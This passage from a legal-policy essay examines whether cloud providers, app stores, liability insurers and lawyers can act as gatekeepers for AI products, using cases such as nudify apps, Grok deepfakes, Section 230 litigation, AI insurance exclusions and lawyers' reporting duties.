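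Limiting the scheme to large jobs protects small providers, but it doesn't stop a large one from favouring itself. A refusal therefore has to depend on something the provider doesn't judge, such as a missing audit report, an expired licence or an order suspending a model. The law could require a cloud provider to carry out a suspension order under the FRONTIER Act if the developer ignored it. The same rules would have to apply to the provider's own models. Heim and colleagues would count a company that runs its own data centres as a provider to itself, so it couldn't escape the rules by calling its computing use internal. But a company is unlikely to cut off its own model, so an outsider would need access to the records and the authority to order a shutdown.

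## App stores

Unlike a cloud provider, an app store inspects a product before customers can get it. Outside China, most phone users get their apps from Apple's App Store or Google Play, so a developer loses a large share of its potential customers if either store refuses it.

### What reviewers check

A developer submits the app with a description, screenshots and a privacy policy, plus a login for the reviewer if the app needs one. At Apple, software checks for copied apps and suspicious changes, and staff judge the app against published guidelines. Apple reviews 90 per cent of submissions in under 24 hours, according to its *App Review*. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* lists 9.1 million submissions in 2025, about 25,000 a day, of which Apple rejected 23 per cent.

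Reviewers mostly find broken or misleading software. In those rejections, Apple cited its performance rules 1.35 million times and its safety rules 151,000 times. The performance rules cover things like crashes and missing information. If an app works with medical hardware, the developer must supply a copy of its regulatory clearance. Checking that document is sensible, but at this speed a reviewer couldn't find out whether the app recommends safe doses for children.

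An app can also change after approval. The model behind it often runs on a server, where the developer can replace it without sending the store an update. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that the company removed nearly 59,000 apps in 2025 because they passed review as puzzles or calculators, for example, and then became tools for fraud.

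### What removal does

Removal takes an app out of the store's search results and stops new downloads. In most countries an iPhone can install apps only from Apple's store, while Android phones accept them from elsewhere. Installed copies usually keep working but get no more updates. In January 2025 a federal statute required Apple to remove 39 apps made by ByteDance, TikTok's owner, from its American store. Apple restored them on 13 February, and Americans who already had TikTok could use it for most of that time.

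The bigger limit on app stores is that a service that loses its app can carry on as a website, which people can open on the same phone. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of websites that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. App stores could not have stopped these sites, which people had visited more than 200 million times in six months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) reports that the lawsuit had led to ten closures by June 2025.

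App stores only partly meet Kraakman's condition that a gatekeeper can reliably prevent the misconduct. They can make a harmful service harder to find and pay for, which probably matters most for casual users.

### Apps that undress people

Apps that make sexual images of real people without their consent are a good test of the stores because they should be easy to police. Both stores ban these apps, and Curl and Rozenshtein report that nearly all American states have outlawed such images. A reviewer without expertise can identify such an app by giving it a photograph and a request.

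In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, searched Google Play and Apple's App Store for words such as "nudify". It uploaded AI-made pictures of clothed women who don't exist and asked the apps to undress them. Its report *Broken Promises* lists 55 such apps on Google Play and 47 in the App Store, or 64 in total, since 38 were in both. DreamFace, which the App Store listed as suitable for nine-year-olds, turned a picture of a woman in a sweater into a video of her dancing topless.

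The group searched again in April. Android Authority (2026) published the new counts, and IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reported the removals that followed. In July, Chiu wrote to both companies demanding that they remove 13 apps, TechSpot reported.

In November the research group AI Forensics described a network of linked apps that showed some customers features hidden from app store reviewers. Someone who installed one of these apps directly from the store got a tool for trying out hairstyles, but someone who came through an advertisement on Meta's platforms could get a different screen, loaded from a website, that made sexual images. The researchers traced 444 apps, most of which were no longer on sale, according to 林 (2026), in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*.

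| Date (2026) | Who looked | App Store | Google Play | What the stores did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Tech Transparency Project | 47 | 55 | Apple removed 28 and Google 31 |
| April | Tech Transparency Project | 18 | 20 | Apple removed 15 and Google 7 |
| July | San Francisco's city attorney | 8 | 5 | Apple removed 3; Google said it had already deleted hundreds of such apps |
| September | AI Forensics (one network only) | 21 | 27 | Apple removed 19 in November; Google had already removed most |

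Each search used a different method, so the smaller numbers after January don't prove that the stores improved. The removals show that Apple's main difficulty was finding these apps. Its app review had approved them, but Apple acted quickly once someone gave it a list. Apple removed 166,899 apps in 2025, only 360 of them for sexual content.

Revenue may have made the stores less interested in acting against nudify apps. The 64 apps in the January search had earned $117 million, and the stores take up to 30 per cent of what users spend inside an app, so their share was at most about $35 million. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) puts the two companies' revenue from nudify apps at $3.9 billion, but Sherman campaigns against the stores, and her figure includes Grok, which has many other uses that people pay for.

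Apple tightened its guidelines in October. According to Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*, apps must now actively prevent and remove intimate images made without consent, including AI-generated ones. Rechsteiner adds that a developer that hides an app's purpose during review risks expulsion from Apple's developer programme. That rule works only if somebody checks for hidden purposes. A tester could do so by installing the app through its advertisements some weeks after approval, just as a surprise inspection would have exposed PIP's unauthorised gel.

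### Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was a harder case because it has many legitimate uses. In January 2026 users of X, Musk's social network, were asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove both X and Grok from their stores until Musk dealt with the problem, but neither company did (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*).

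Apple had privately pressured xAI, as a letter to the senators revealed in April. Apple decided that X had largely fixed its violations, but it rejected an update to Grok and warned that it might remove the app, according to MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026). The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple approved a further submission.

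This is the best evidence that a store can make a powerful AI company repair a product. Apple got a change by threatening refusal, without taking the chatbot away from everyone who used it for something else. But it acted in secret, so nobody outside could judge whether the fix was good enough. Apple was also in a delicate position because xAI had sued it in August 2025, alleging that the App Store favoured ChatGPT. A public record of the demand and of the test that Grok finally passed would have protected Apple as well as the public.

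Victims began a class action against xAI, the maker of Grok, on 23 January, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). Sherman reports that in November Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. In May, a coalition of 55 groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, asked state attorneys general to take legal action against the app stores (EPIC, 2026).

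In its July letters, San Francisco went furthest against the stores, accusing Apple and Google of aiding and abetting illegal pornography by hosting the apps, processing payments and taking a cut. California law applies to anyone who knowingly facilitates such images or recklessly helps to make them, and since 2025 it has let victims sue intermediaries, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026). Recklessness is a much lower standard than the deliberate participation the Supreme Court required in the *Twitter* case. San Francisco claims that the companies had known about the payments for nearly a year.

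### Section 230 and the payment

A claim against an app store over an unsafe AI app must overcome Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Judges have generally counted other companies' apps as such information. A separate clause protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith. A store is therefore fairly safe from lawsuits whether it keeps an app or removes it.

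Section 230 does not protect a store from liability for its own conduct. In a long-running California case, gamblers sued Apple, Google and Facebook's owner over casino-style games that sell virtual chips. Judge Edward Davila considered three theories of liability (*In re Google Play Store*). In 2022 he held that Section 230 barred the claims that the companies had promoted the games and had helped developers make more money from them. He allowed the claim that they had processed payments for the chips, because it rested on what he called "the platforms' own bad acts" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Punts On Online Gamblers' Suits Against Tech Platforms*).

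The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sent the case back without settling the question. Davila then ruled the same way, writing that "payment processing is not an act of publishing", as MediaPost's *Tech Platforms Can't Shake Suit Over Casino Apps* reported. The companies appealed again, and the Ninth Circuit was still receiving briefs in July 2026. They argue that they offer the same payment service to every app, so the service does not contribute to what makes a particular game illegal. The gamblers reply that they are suing businesses for selling and profiting from illegal products (EPIC).

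Earlier appeal rulings support Davila. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a Santa Monica ordinance that barred rental websites from taking bookings for unregistered homes, because the ordinance regulated transactions rather than listings. The same year, another appeals court held that Section 230 didn't protect Amazon from a claim over a headlamp that had burned down a house, because the claim concerned a product rather than speech. Amazon still won, because it had never owned the headlamp and so wasn't its seller under Maryland law.

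The distinction between processing payments and promoting apps gives odd results for AI apps. According to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026), the stores' search suggestions and advertisements sometimes led people straight to nudify apps. That looks worse than processing a payment, but Davila held that Section 230 protects promotion. A patient injured by a free medical app would also have no claim under a theory based on payment processing, even if the store had ignored many warnings, because the store would have processed no payment.

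A state that wants to make app stores responsible would therefore do best to copy Santa Monica and forbid them to process payments for an app once officials have notified them that it is illegal. Covering free apps too would probably take an act of Congress.

### Age checks

Several states have given app stores a different duty, controlling children's access to apps. Texas's App Store Accountability Act requires a store to verify users' ages using commercially reasonable methods, link each child's account to a parent's, and get the parent's permission before the child downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase. Developers must give their apps age ratings (Biometric Update's *App store age verification law back on in Texas*). Utah passed the first law of this kind in 2025, Louisiana has one too, and Congress has considered a national version.

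The Texas law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but in December 2025 Judge Robert Pitman blocked it, comparing it to making bookshops check every customer's age at the door and get a parent's consent before a child could enter (*Judge blocks Texas app store age verification law*). On 4 June 2026 a higher court, the Fifth Circuit, suspended his order, so Texas can enforce the law while its appeal continues (Morrison Foerster's *Texas App Store Law Takes Effect After Fifth Circuit Stays Preliminary Injunction* (2026)). The judges thought Texas was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas App Store Injunction Remains Blocked, Fifth Circuit Says* (2026). The challengers then asked the Supreme Court to intervene.

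These laws suit a store better than a general duty to keep unsafe apps out, because a store knows its account holders and a regulator can easily check whether it asked for their ages. But parents rely on a rating that originates with the developer, and 31 of the apps in the April search were rated suitable for minors. Checking who downloads a nudify app also doesn't protect the people whose photos are altered with it.

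### Who pays in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it online. Victims still don't have to prove carelessness, and courts can order the defendant to disclose evidence. The directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It also tries to ensure that victims have someone inside the EU to sue.

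Suppose a company in Singapore sells the medical app through an app store to a patient in Lyon. The app, which runs on an American developer's model, recommends a dangerous dose. The patient suffers €200,000 of harm, and the Singapore company has €50,000 left.

| Who may have to pay | When | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer | Always | The Singapore company, which can't pay in full |
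| The maker of a faulty component | If its component made the product defective | The American developer, if the model caused the error |
| The importer | If the manufacturer is outside the EU | Possibly nobody, since the patient downloaded the app directly |
| The authorised representative, which acts for the manufacturer in the EU | If the manufacturer is outside the EU | Whoever the Singapore company appointed |
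| A fulfilment company, which stores and ships goods | If there is no importer or representative | Nobody, because the app is a download |
| A distributor | If the victim can't identify any of the above in the EU and the distributor doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month | Perhaps the app store |
| An online platform | As for a distributor, and only if an average consumer would think the product came from the platform or a trader under its control | Perhaps the app store |

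If the app counts as a medical device, EU law already requires the Singapore company to appoint a representative. The patient can claim the full €200,000 from that representative, which may then try to recover the money from the company. If the American developer is also liable, the patient can choose which of them to pursue.

If the company has avoided medical device law by calling its product a wellness app, it may have no representative, and the American developer may have no office in Europe. The patient then writes to the store, which has a month to name somebody in the EU. Naming the company in Singapore isn't enough. The store would reply that each listing shows the developer's name, so no ordinary customer thinks Apple or Google made the app. The patient could answer that a store which reviews the app, delivers it and takes the money is a distributor, and a distributor can't use that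 defence. The courts will have to decide whether the store is a distributor.

The directive's list of liable parties omits notified bodies and auditors but includes a foreign developer's EU representative, which is liable without fault and without a cap for software it neither wrote nor tested. A careful representative will ask to see test results before taking on an AI company, which would make it a gatekeeper that needs no license. A store can protect itself by refusing any foreign app whose developer has no EU representative, which reviewers can check as easily as a medical clearance. But the directive doesn't require the representative to have money or insurance, so a store could satisfy it by naming a firm that can't pay damages.

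## Insurers

Liability insurers have a reason to prevent injuries even without a gatekeeper law, because they have already agreed to cover their clients' damages. If a patient wins damages from the company behind the medical app, that company's insurer pays, whereas the app store keeps its commission and pays only if a court makes it. But an insurer owes only what its client owes, so it loses nothing if the patients can't win in court.

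Insurers can already stop people from doing some things by refusing to cover them. American lenders rarely give a mortgage on an uninsured house, and most states forbid uninsured driving. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), insurers have less power over AI developers, although business customers usually expect a supplier to carry general liability and cyber policies. Trout works for a start-up that certifies and insures AI systems, but the company didn't pay for the article.

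### How an insurer restrains a client

Insurance can make clients less careful, because the insurer will pay for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) discusses several ways insurers limit it, in policies ranging from car insurance to cover for lawyers.

An insurer could charge the app company $200,000 a year if the company tests every update and $600,000 if it doesn't. It could make the policy conditional on a pharmacist approving the dosing rules, and refuse a claim if the company had stopped using the pharmacist without telling the insurer. It could inspect the test results before renewing the policy. It could exclude injuries caused by advice about children, so that the company would have to pay for them itself or switch that function off. It could also make the company pay the first part of every claim, or refuse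 to insure the company.

Most liability policies last a year, so an insurer can reassess the risk at each renewal, unlike an app store that reviews a product once. But the policyholder may be able to switch to a rival that asks fewer questions. Refusing a claim is also a crude penalty, because it may leave an injured patient without compensation.

### A $500 million policy and a $5 billion harm

Suppose a developer's model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster that does $5 billion of harm, and the developer's insurance pays up to $500 million. Extra tests that halved the chance would prevent $25 million of harm a year on average. The insurer would bear at most a tenth of the loss, so the tests would save it only $2.5 million a year, and it can't afford to offer a bigger discount. If the tests cost $15 million, the discount won't persuade the developer to run them, even though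 they would prevent more harm than they cost. The policy limit would have to be at least $3 billion for the discount to cover the cost.

An insurer whose policy covers a tenth of the harm often expects to bear less than that. If victims have a one in four chance of winning their case, it expects to bear 2.5 per cent of the harm. Insurers also pass on part of their large policies to reinsurers, which insure insurers. If the insurer kept a fifth of this policy, it would expect to bear 0.5 per cent. Reinsurers would bear the other 2 per cent, but they usually know less about the developer.

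The policy limit also removes the insurer's reason to make a very large disaster smaller. An emergency shutdown system that reduced the harm from $5 billion to $1 billion would spare victims $4 billion in losses, but the insurer would still pay its full $500 million limit.

How much the policy adds depends on what the client could pay without it.

| Client | Client pays | Insurer pays | Victims go without |
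|---|---|---|---|
| App company worth $50 million, uninsured | $50 million | Nothing | $4,950 million |
| The same company with the policy | $50 million | $500 million | $4,450 million |
| Frontier developer worth $500 billion, uninsured | $5,000 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| The same developer with the policy | $4,500 million | $500 million | Nothing |

Because the app company is judgment-proof, the policy raises the money at stake from 1 per cent of the harm to 11 per cent. For the frontier developer, the policy leaves the total unchanged and moves a tenth of it to the insurer. That could still help if the insurer judges the risk better than the developer does.

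### Whether insurers make clients safer

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can often do a regulator's job better than the government, because setting safety standards and checking behaviour both take information that insurers are sometimes better at collecting and using. Their shorter version for the Cato Institute adds that government regulators are not paid for performance. An insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. Trout notes that solvency rules also force European insurers to study rare disasters, by requiring them to hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5 per cent confidence.

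Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, are the leading sceptics. They accept that insurers try to offset moral hazard, but doubt that insured companies often end up safer than uninsured ones. According to Trout's summary, the sceptics also argue that some insurers charge too little to win customers, fail to coordinate with each other, and encourage clients to tick boxes or hide information. Insurers have an incentive to do the last of these. In the example, advice that halved the victims' chance of winning would save the insurer as much as tests that halved the chance of disaster, and would probably be much cheaper.

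The sceptics' best recent evidence comes from cyber insurance. Insurers had little data on past losses, and checking a client properly took technical expertise and intrusive access to its systems, according to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026). Semafor reports that they suffered massive losses before raising prices and narrowing cover. Many then began to require basic precautions, such as two-factor login for staff. After a breach, insurers commonly send lawyers, who hire investigators so that the findings stay confidential. Research by Schwarcz and others found that these lawyers often discourage written reports, which protects the client in court but prevents others from learning from the breach.

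Evan Greenberg, CEO of the large insurer Chubb, said in October 2026 that the industry could deal with AI liability as it had dealt with earlier emerging risks (Hemenway 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*). If cyber insurance is a guide, insurers could misprice AI policies for several years before they manage this.

Nuclear power supports the other side. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American operators' liability for a radiation accident at the amount of insurance available to their industry. Each large plant buys $500 million of ordinary insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. An owner in Ohio therefore loses money if a plant in Georgia melts down. After the Three Mile Island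 accident in 1979, the owners set up a joint body to inspect each other's plants, and the mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants considers that body's ratings when setting premiums.

This is probably the best example of insurance restraining a dangerous industry, but federal inspectors also oversee every plant and can shut it down, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from insurance. The arrangement also covers far less than a worst-case accident could cost. The 2011 Fukushima disaster has cost Japan well over $100 billion.

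Trout thinks insurers do the most good where a disaster would hurt outsiders rather than customers, because only customers can respond by leaving the company. He adds that managers tend to neglect rare disasters because they hold their jobs for only a few years, and that a premium makes them pay for the risk now.

### Standard policies now exclude generative AI

Until recently, most liability policies didn't mention AI, so they covered it by default. American insurers take much of their standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for physical injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. Another removes it only for harms such as defamation, and the third removes it for injury and damage from a company's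 products or finished work.

ISO defines generative AI as any system that learns from data and can create content or responses (Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). The medical app easily fits this definition. If the maker's general liability policy included the broadest exclusion, the maker would have to pay injured patients itself or find separate cover.

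Nobody seems to know how many insurers use these exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, didn't know in July 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, told the magazine that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them and that she expected rapid adoption. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI. This tends to help the client, because American courts usually read an ambiguous policy against the insurer that wrote it. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

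The insurer Berkley went further in 2025 with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and managers of employee benefit plans. The exclusion rules out coverage for almost any use or development of AI, including a client's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

An exclusion can make a wealthy client more careful, because the client again has to pay for its own accidents. It has little effect on an app company worth $50 million, which has less to lose and no longer has an insurer checking its tests. Lam helped write such exclusions, but his argument that without them insurers might refuse some clients altogether is plausible.

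### Policies and certificates for AI agents

Some insurers have begun to sell AI liability coverage that others exclude. In November 2026 Cowbell announced a separate liability policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). EconoFact describes most AI policies as limited and notes that older policies may already have covered many of the same risks.

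The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, combines insurance with auditing. It launched publicly in July 2025 with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that has more than 50 requirements, including on safety, security and reliability. Insurance Journal reported that AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani used to be chief operating officer of METR. Another co-founder, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that an agent that passes the audit could get better insurance terms, much as a car with airbags does. The agent must then pass technical tests every quarter, so a company that swaps its model after certification has at most a few months before the next check.

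In October 2026 AIUC joined with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, to offer a combined review (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an accountant's report on a company's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality. SOC 2 reports are already routine in software sales, so the pairing could spread AIUC-1 quickly. The accountants check the company's procedures, and AIUC-1 adds tests of what the agent does. One product from the accounting firm KPMG went through more than 900 of these tests, including attempts to trick it with hidden instructions (KPMG 2026).

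AIUC sells certification, audits and insurance, so it has the same conflict of interest as the credit rating agencies unless it also loses money on bad certificates. A lenient audit will cost it more than the fee is worth if it pays a large share of the claims itself, but will bring in more business if it mostly arranges policies for other insurers on commission. A customer should ask who pays the claims. The outside accountant who performs the audit does not. Comparing the claim rates of certified agents and similar uncertified ones would show whether the standard works, but the scheme is probably too young to have that data.

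### How far the largest developers are insured

OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report that Insurance Journal summarised. One person told the newspaper that the figure was much lower, and everyone it spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the claims OpenAI might face. A payout of $300 million would cover 6 per cent of a $5 billion harm. OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its investors' money instead (The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*). If a company insures itself this way, no outside insurer can refuse to cover it.

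Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors. When the company filed to sell shares in October 2026, it warned that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the insurance industry can cover. It also disclosed that it had promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

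Trout estimates that no company in any industry has more than about $20 billion of commercial cover. Existing policies also almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiation and critical infrastructure failures, so they would not cover several of the disasters that AI laws are meant to prevent. Insurers therefore have some influence over businesses that use AI agents, but very little over the companies that train the most capable models.

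### When an insurer inspects badly

Insurers that inspect their clients risk being sued by the people who get hurt. In *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope* (1964), a hoist at a building site fell, killing or injuring the workers riding in it. The insurer had advertised its safety service, and its engineers had inspected the site. Illinois's highest court upheld a verdict against the insurer, on reasoning close to section 324A, the rule under which victims might sue a careless AI auditor.

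Many state legislatures then barred such suits. Under workers' compensation law, employees get guaranteed benefits in exchange for giving up the right to sue their employer, and Illinois extended the employer's protection to insurers that advise on safety. Legislators worried that insurers would stop inspecting sites to avoid being sued for careless inspections. Pennsylvania's statute covers property and liability insurers more generally, but it still allows suits over gross negligence and over inspections required by a separate written service contract. Insurers also protect themselves by stating in standard commercial policies that their inspections serve only to decide whether to insure the client and at what price, and are not safety inspections.

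This immunity is easier to justify than the one in the FRONTIER Act, because an insurer that misses a fault must still pay under its policy, whereas a licensed verifier would usually pay nothing. The justification is weaker when the harm exceeds the policy limit, or when the insurer also sells a safety certificate that its client shows to customers as evidence of safety. A state that wants insurers to examine AI systems could bar suits over inspections they make to price policies, and allow suits over certificates they sell.

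### Compulsory insurance

If insurers restrain only their clients, requiring AI companies to buy insurance would extend that restraint to more of them, but evidence from car insurance suggests it could also increase harm. The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that compulsory insurance laws reduced the number of uninsured drivers, but that traffic deaths rose as more drivers became insured. Insurance compensated victims, but it apparently also made some drivers less careful.

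The law professor Gabriel Weil wants AI developers to carry insurance mainly because some could not pay for the harm they might cause. According to Trout, Weil would prefer the insurance to pay only after the company has used up its own assets. Suppose the app company, worth $50 million, must have a $500 million policy. With ordinary cover, it would pay little more than its deductible for a $40 million accident. Under Weil's version it would pay the whole $40 million, so it would have as much reason to be careful as an uninsured company. In a $5 billion disaster, the company and the insurer would together pay $550 million under either version.

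The drawback is that more accidents would bankrupt the company, and victims might have to wait for the bankruptcy to finish. Weil's version would also add little oversight of the richest developers. The insurer of a company worth $500 billion would owe nothing until the harm passed that amount, so it would have no reason to inspect for risks of $5 billion in harm. That is acceptable if the prospect of losing its own wealth makes the developer careful.

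Trout suggests that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave much the same if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because competition and overconfidence influence them more. This is a guess about two people, but if he is right, insurers are useful mainly because they can inspect developers and refuse to cover them. He proposes a narrow requirement for a few major developers to insure against catastrophes that hurt outsiders, ideally through a single mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. He would ban pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself. He thinks a broad requirement with low coverage limits would be worse.

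If developers all insured through a single mutual, which they would own, they could not shop for a lenient insurer, and each would help pay for the others' disasters, as reactor owners do. But the members would be rivals, and they might refuse to let the mutual's inspectors see their research, agree on weak standards, or use membership to keep out a new competitor. A regulator would have to approve the mutual's standards and hear appeals from companies it rejects. Cover of $20 billion would pay for a $5 billion loss in full but only 0.4 per cent of a $5 trillion loss.

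Insurers might also refuse to sell the cover, as the rating agencies refused to sign in 2010, which would turn the requirement into a ban. That may be right if they refuse because a model is dangerous, but not if they refuse because they have no data. Congress avoided the problem for nuclear power by requiring only as much insurance as the market could supply. Trout has suggested elsewhere that the government could insure the remaining risk and charge each developer according to how dangerous its work is. Officials would then have to estimate a risk that insurers had declined to price, but developers would at least pay something for it.

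## Lawyers, and the underwriters of share offerings

An insurer knows only what an applicant tells it, and a company usually tells its lawyers far more because they have to keep its secrets. This makes lawyers the most disputed gatekeepers. They may be the only outsiders who hear of a danger in time, but a client would tell them less if it expected them to report it.

Cunningham places lawyers and auditors at opposite ends of a spectrum. Auditors test disclosures that others have written, while lawyers help to write the disclosures and design the deals. A lawyer who can't persuade a client to correct a false statement can resign, which may stop the deal, but the lawyer normally keeps the reason confidential.

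### Kaye Scholer

Lincoln Savings and Loan, a California savings bank, collapsed in 1989 and cost taxpayers around $3 billion. The New York law firm Kaye Scholer had represented it before federal bank examiners. In March 1992 the Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings banks, accused the firm of knowingly aiding Lincoln's violations. It demanded $275 million and moved to freeze the firm's assets. Within a week Kaye Scholer agreed to pay $41 million, and two of its partners accepted lifetime bans on representing banks and savings institutions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lincoln Savings’ Law Firm to Pay U.S. $41 Million* (1992).

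The government alleged that the law firm Kaye Scholer had deceived regulators and delayed their efforts to deal with Lincoln, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Yes-Men Professionals* reported. For example, the firm had allegedly praised Lincoln's care in making loans although its own lawyers knew that the loan files were deficient. Kaye Scholer's defenders replied that it was acting as an advocate, and that an advocate doesn't have to volunteer the weaknesses in a client's case. The government argued that Lincoln owed its examiners accurate information, and that the firm had taken on this duty by answering the examiners on Lincoln's behalf.

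The case settled, so no court decided who was right. Bar leaders protested that the agency was rewriting professional ethics, and legal scholars have disagreed about whether it was.

A law on AI could avoid much of the argument over client secrets by treating false statements differently from silence. If a lawyer tells a regulator that a developer ran a safety test, knowing that it didn't, punishing the lawyer doesn't force anyone to reveal a secret. Freezing a law firm's assets is harder to defend, because a firm that can't use its money may have to settle before anyone tests the charges. A judge should hear the firm before any freeze.

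### Reporting up the ladder

Enron's main outside law firm, Vinson & Elkins, looked into an employee's warning about the accounts in 2001 and advised against a wider investigation. Section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act then required the SEC to set minimum standards for lawyers who practise before it, including those who advise companies on their filings. Since August 2003, the SEC's rules have required a lawyer who finds evidence of a material breach of securities law, or of a duty that managers or directors owe the company, to report it to the chief legal officer. If the response is inadequate, the lawyer must go to the board or a committee of independent directors.

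The rule applies only when credible evidence would make it unreasonable for a competent lawyer not to conclude that a violation is reasonably likely. A junior lawyer can comply by telling a supervisor.

The SEC had proposed a much stronger rule in November 2002. If the board didn't act on a continuing violation likely to cause investors substantial harm, an outside lawyer would have had to resign, tell the SEC, and disown any filing the lawyer thought misleading. People called this "noisy withdrawal" because others would guess that something was wrong even though the lawyer gave no details. After the bar objected, the SEC suggested that the company could report the resignation instead, but it never adopted either version. Auditors, by contrast, have had to make sure since 1995 that the SEC learns of certain illegal acts that a client's board won't deal with.

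The SEC has hardly enforced even the weaker rules, as Allison Herren Lee, then a commissioner, complained in a March 2022 speech. Private parties can't sue under the rules, and the SEC can rarely prove a breach without learning what a lawyer knew, which the client can usually keep secret. An AI law could require the chief legal officer to keep a dated log of lawyers' reports and the board's responses, and let a regulator inspect it. The regulator would have reason to look more closely at a company whose lawyers had reported nothing in five years.

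### Whether lawyers should be gatekeepers

Coffee left lawyers out of his insurance plan for auditors, but he wanted the SEC to require the lawyer responsible for a company's disclosures to certify that they appeared accurate and that the lawyer knew of no important omission. Lawyers already give underwriters similar assurances in a private letter in most large share offerings, and Coffee's proposal would extend these assurances to the public.

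Jill Fisch and Kenneth Rosen, two law professors, doubted in 2003 that new duties for lawyers would prevent another Enron. Their doubt fits the facts of the case. Enron's directors already knew that the finance chief ran the partnerships, and they had waived the conflict-of-interest rules for him, so a lawyer who reported the arrangement to them would have told them nothing new. Reporting upwards works only if the people at the top don't already know about the problem, or would be embarrassed to have the warning in writing.

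The bar's main objection is that clients will stop confiding in lawyers who might inform on them. Nobody has measured this effect well, but it is plausible for AI. Engineers may send worrying test results to a lawyer partly because the law protects the exchange, and a developer could stop sending them. The objection is much weaker against reports to the board. The client is the company, not the manager who wants to ship the product, so telling the board reveals nothing outside the client.

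Another problem with relying on law firms is the loop Eckstein and Shapira describe, in which managers say they relied on respected advisers and the advisers say they relied on what managers told them. If the company sues its adviser, the doctrine of *in pari delicto* may block the claim, because courts are reluctant to help one wrongdoer recover from another. Eckstein and Shapira would stop prosecutors from giving companies credit for hiring outside experts unless the experts face real liability or at least publish their work. They would also cap the damages.

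The same caution should apply to AI developers. In 2024 the law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events around Sam Altman's brief dismissal as OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI published a summary but not the report, so outsiders had little basis for judging the review.

### What a lawyer may say about a danger to life

Before a release, a developer's lawyers may see the draft safety documents, complaints about earlier versions, and any test result that could lead to a lawsuit. Suppose the medical app gives a dangerous dose once in 100,000 answers. The company expects it to give 10 million answers a year, about 100 of them dangerous, and the managers decide to release it anyway.

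Each US state sets its own rules for lawyers, mostly based on a model from the American Bar Association. The model permits a lawyer to disclose a client's secrets to prevent "reasonably certain" death or serious injury. The official commentary gives the example of a client that has accidentally polluted a town's water supply. The app's lawyer could probably disclose the danger under this rule, because somebody is nearly certain to be hurt.

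A lawyer for a frontier developer might not be allowed to reveal confidential information to prevent a catastrophe, because the rule requires death or serious injury to be reasonably certain. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone kill a million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths, but no death is reasonably certain. The rule therefore suits a steady stream of injuries better than the rare catastrophes that most AI safety laws address.

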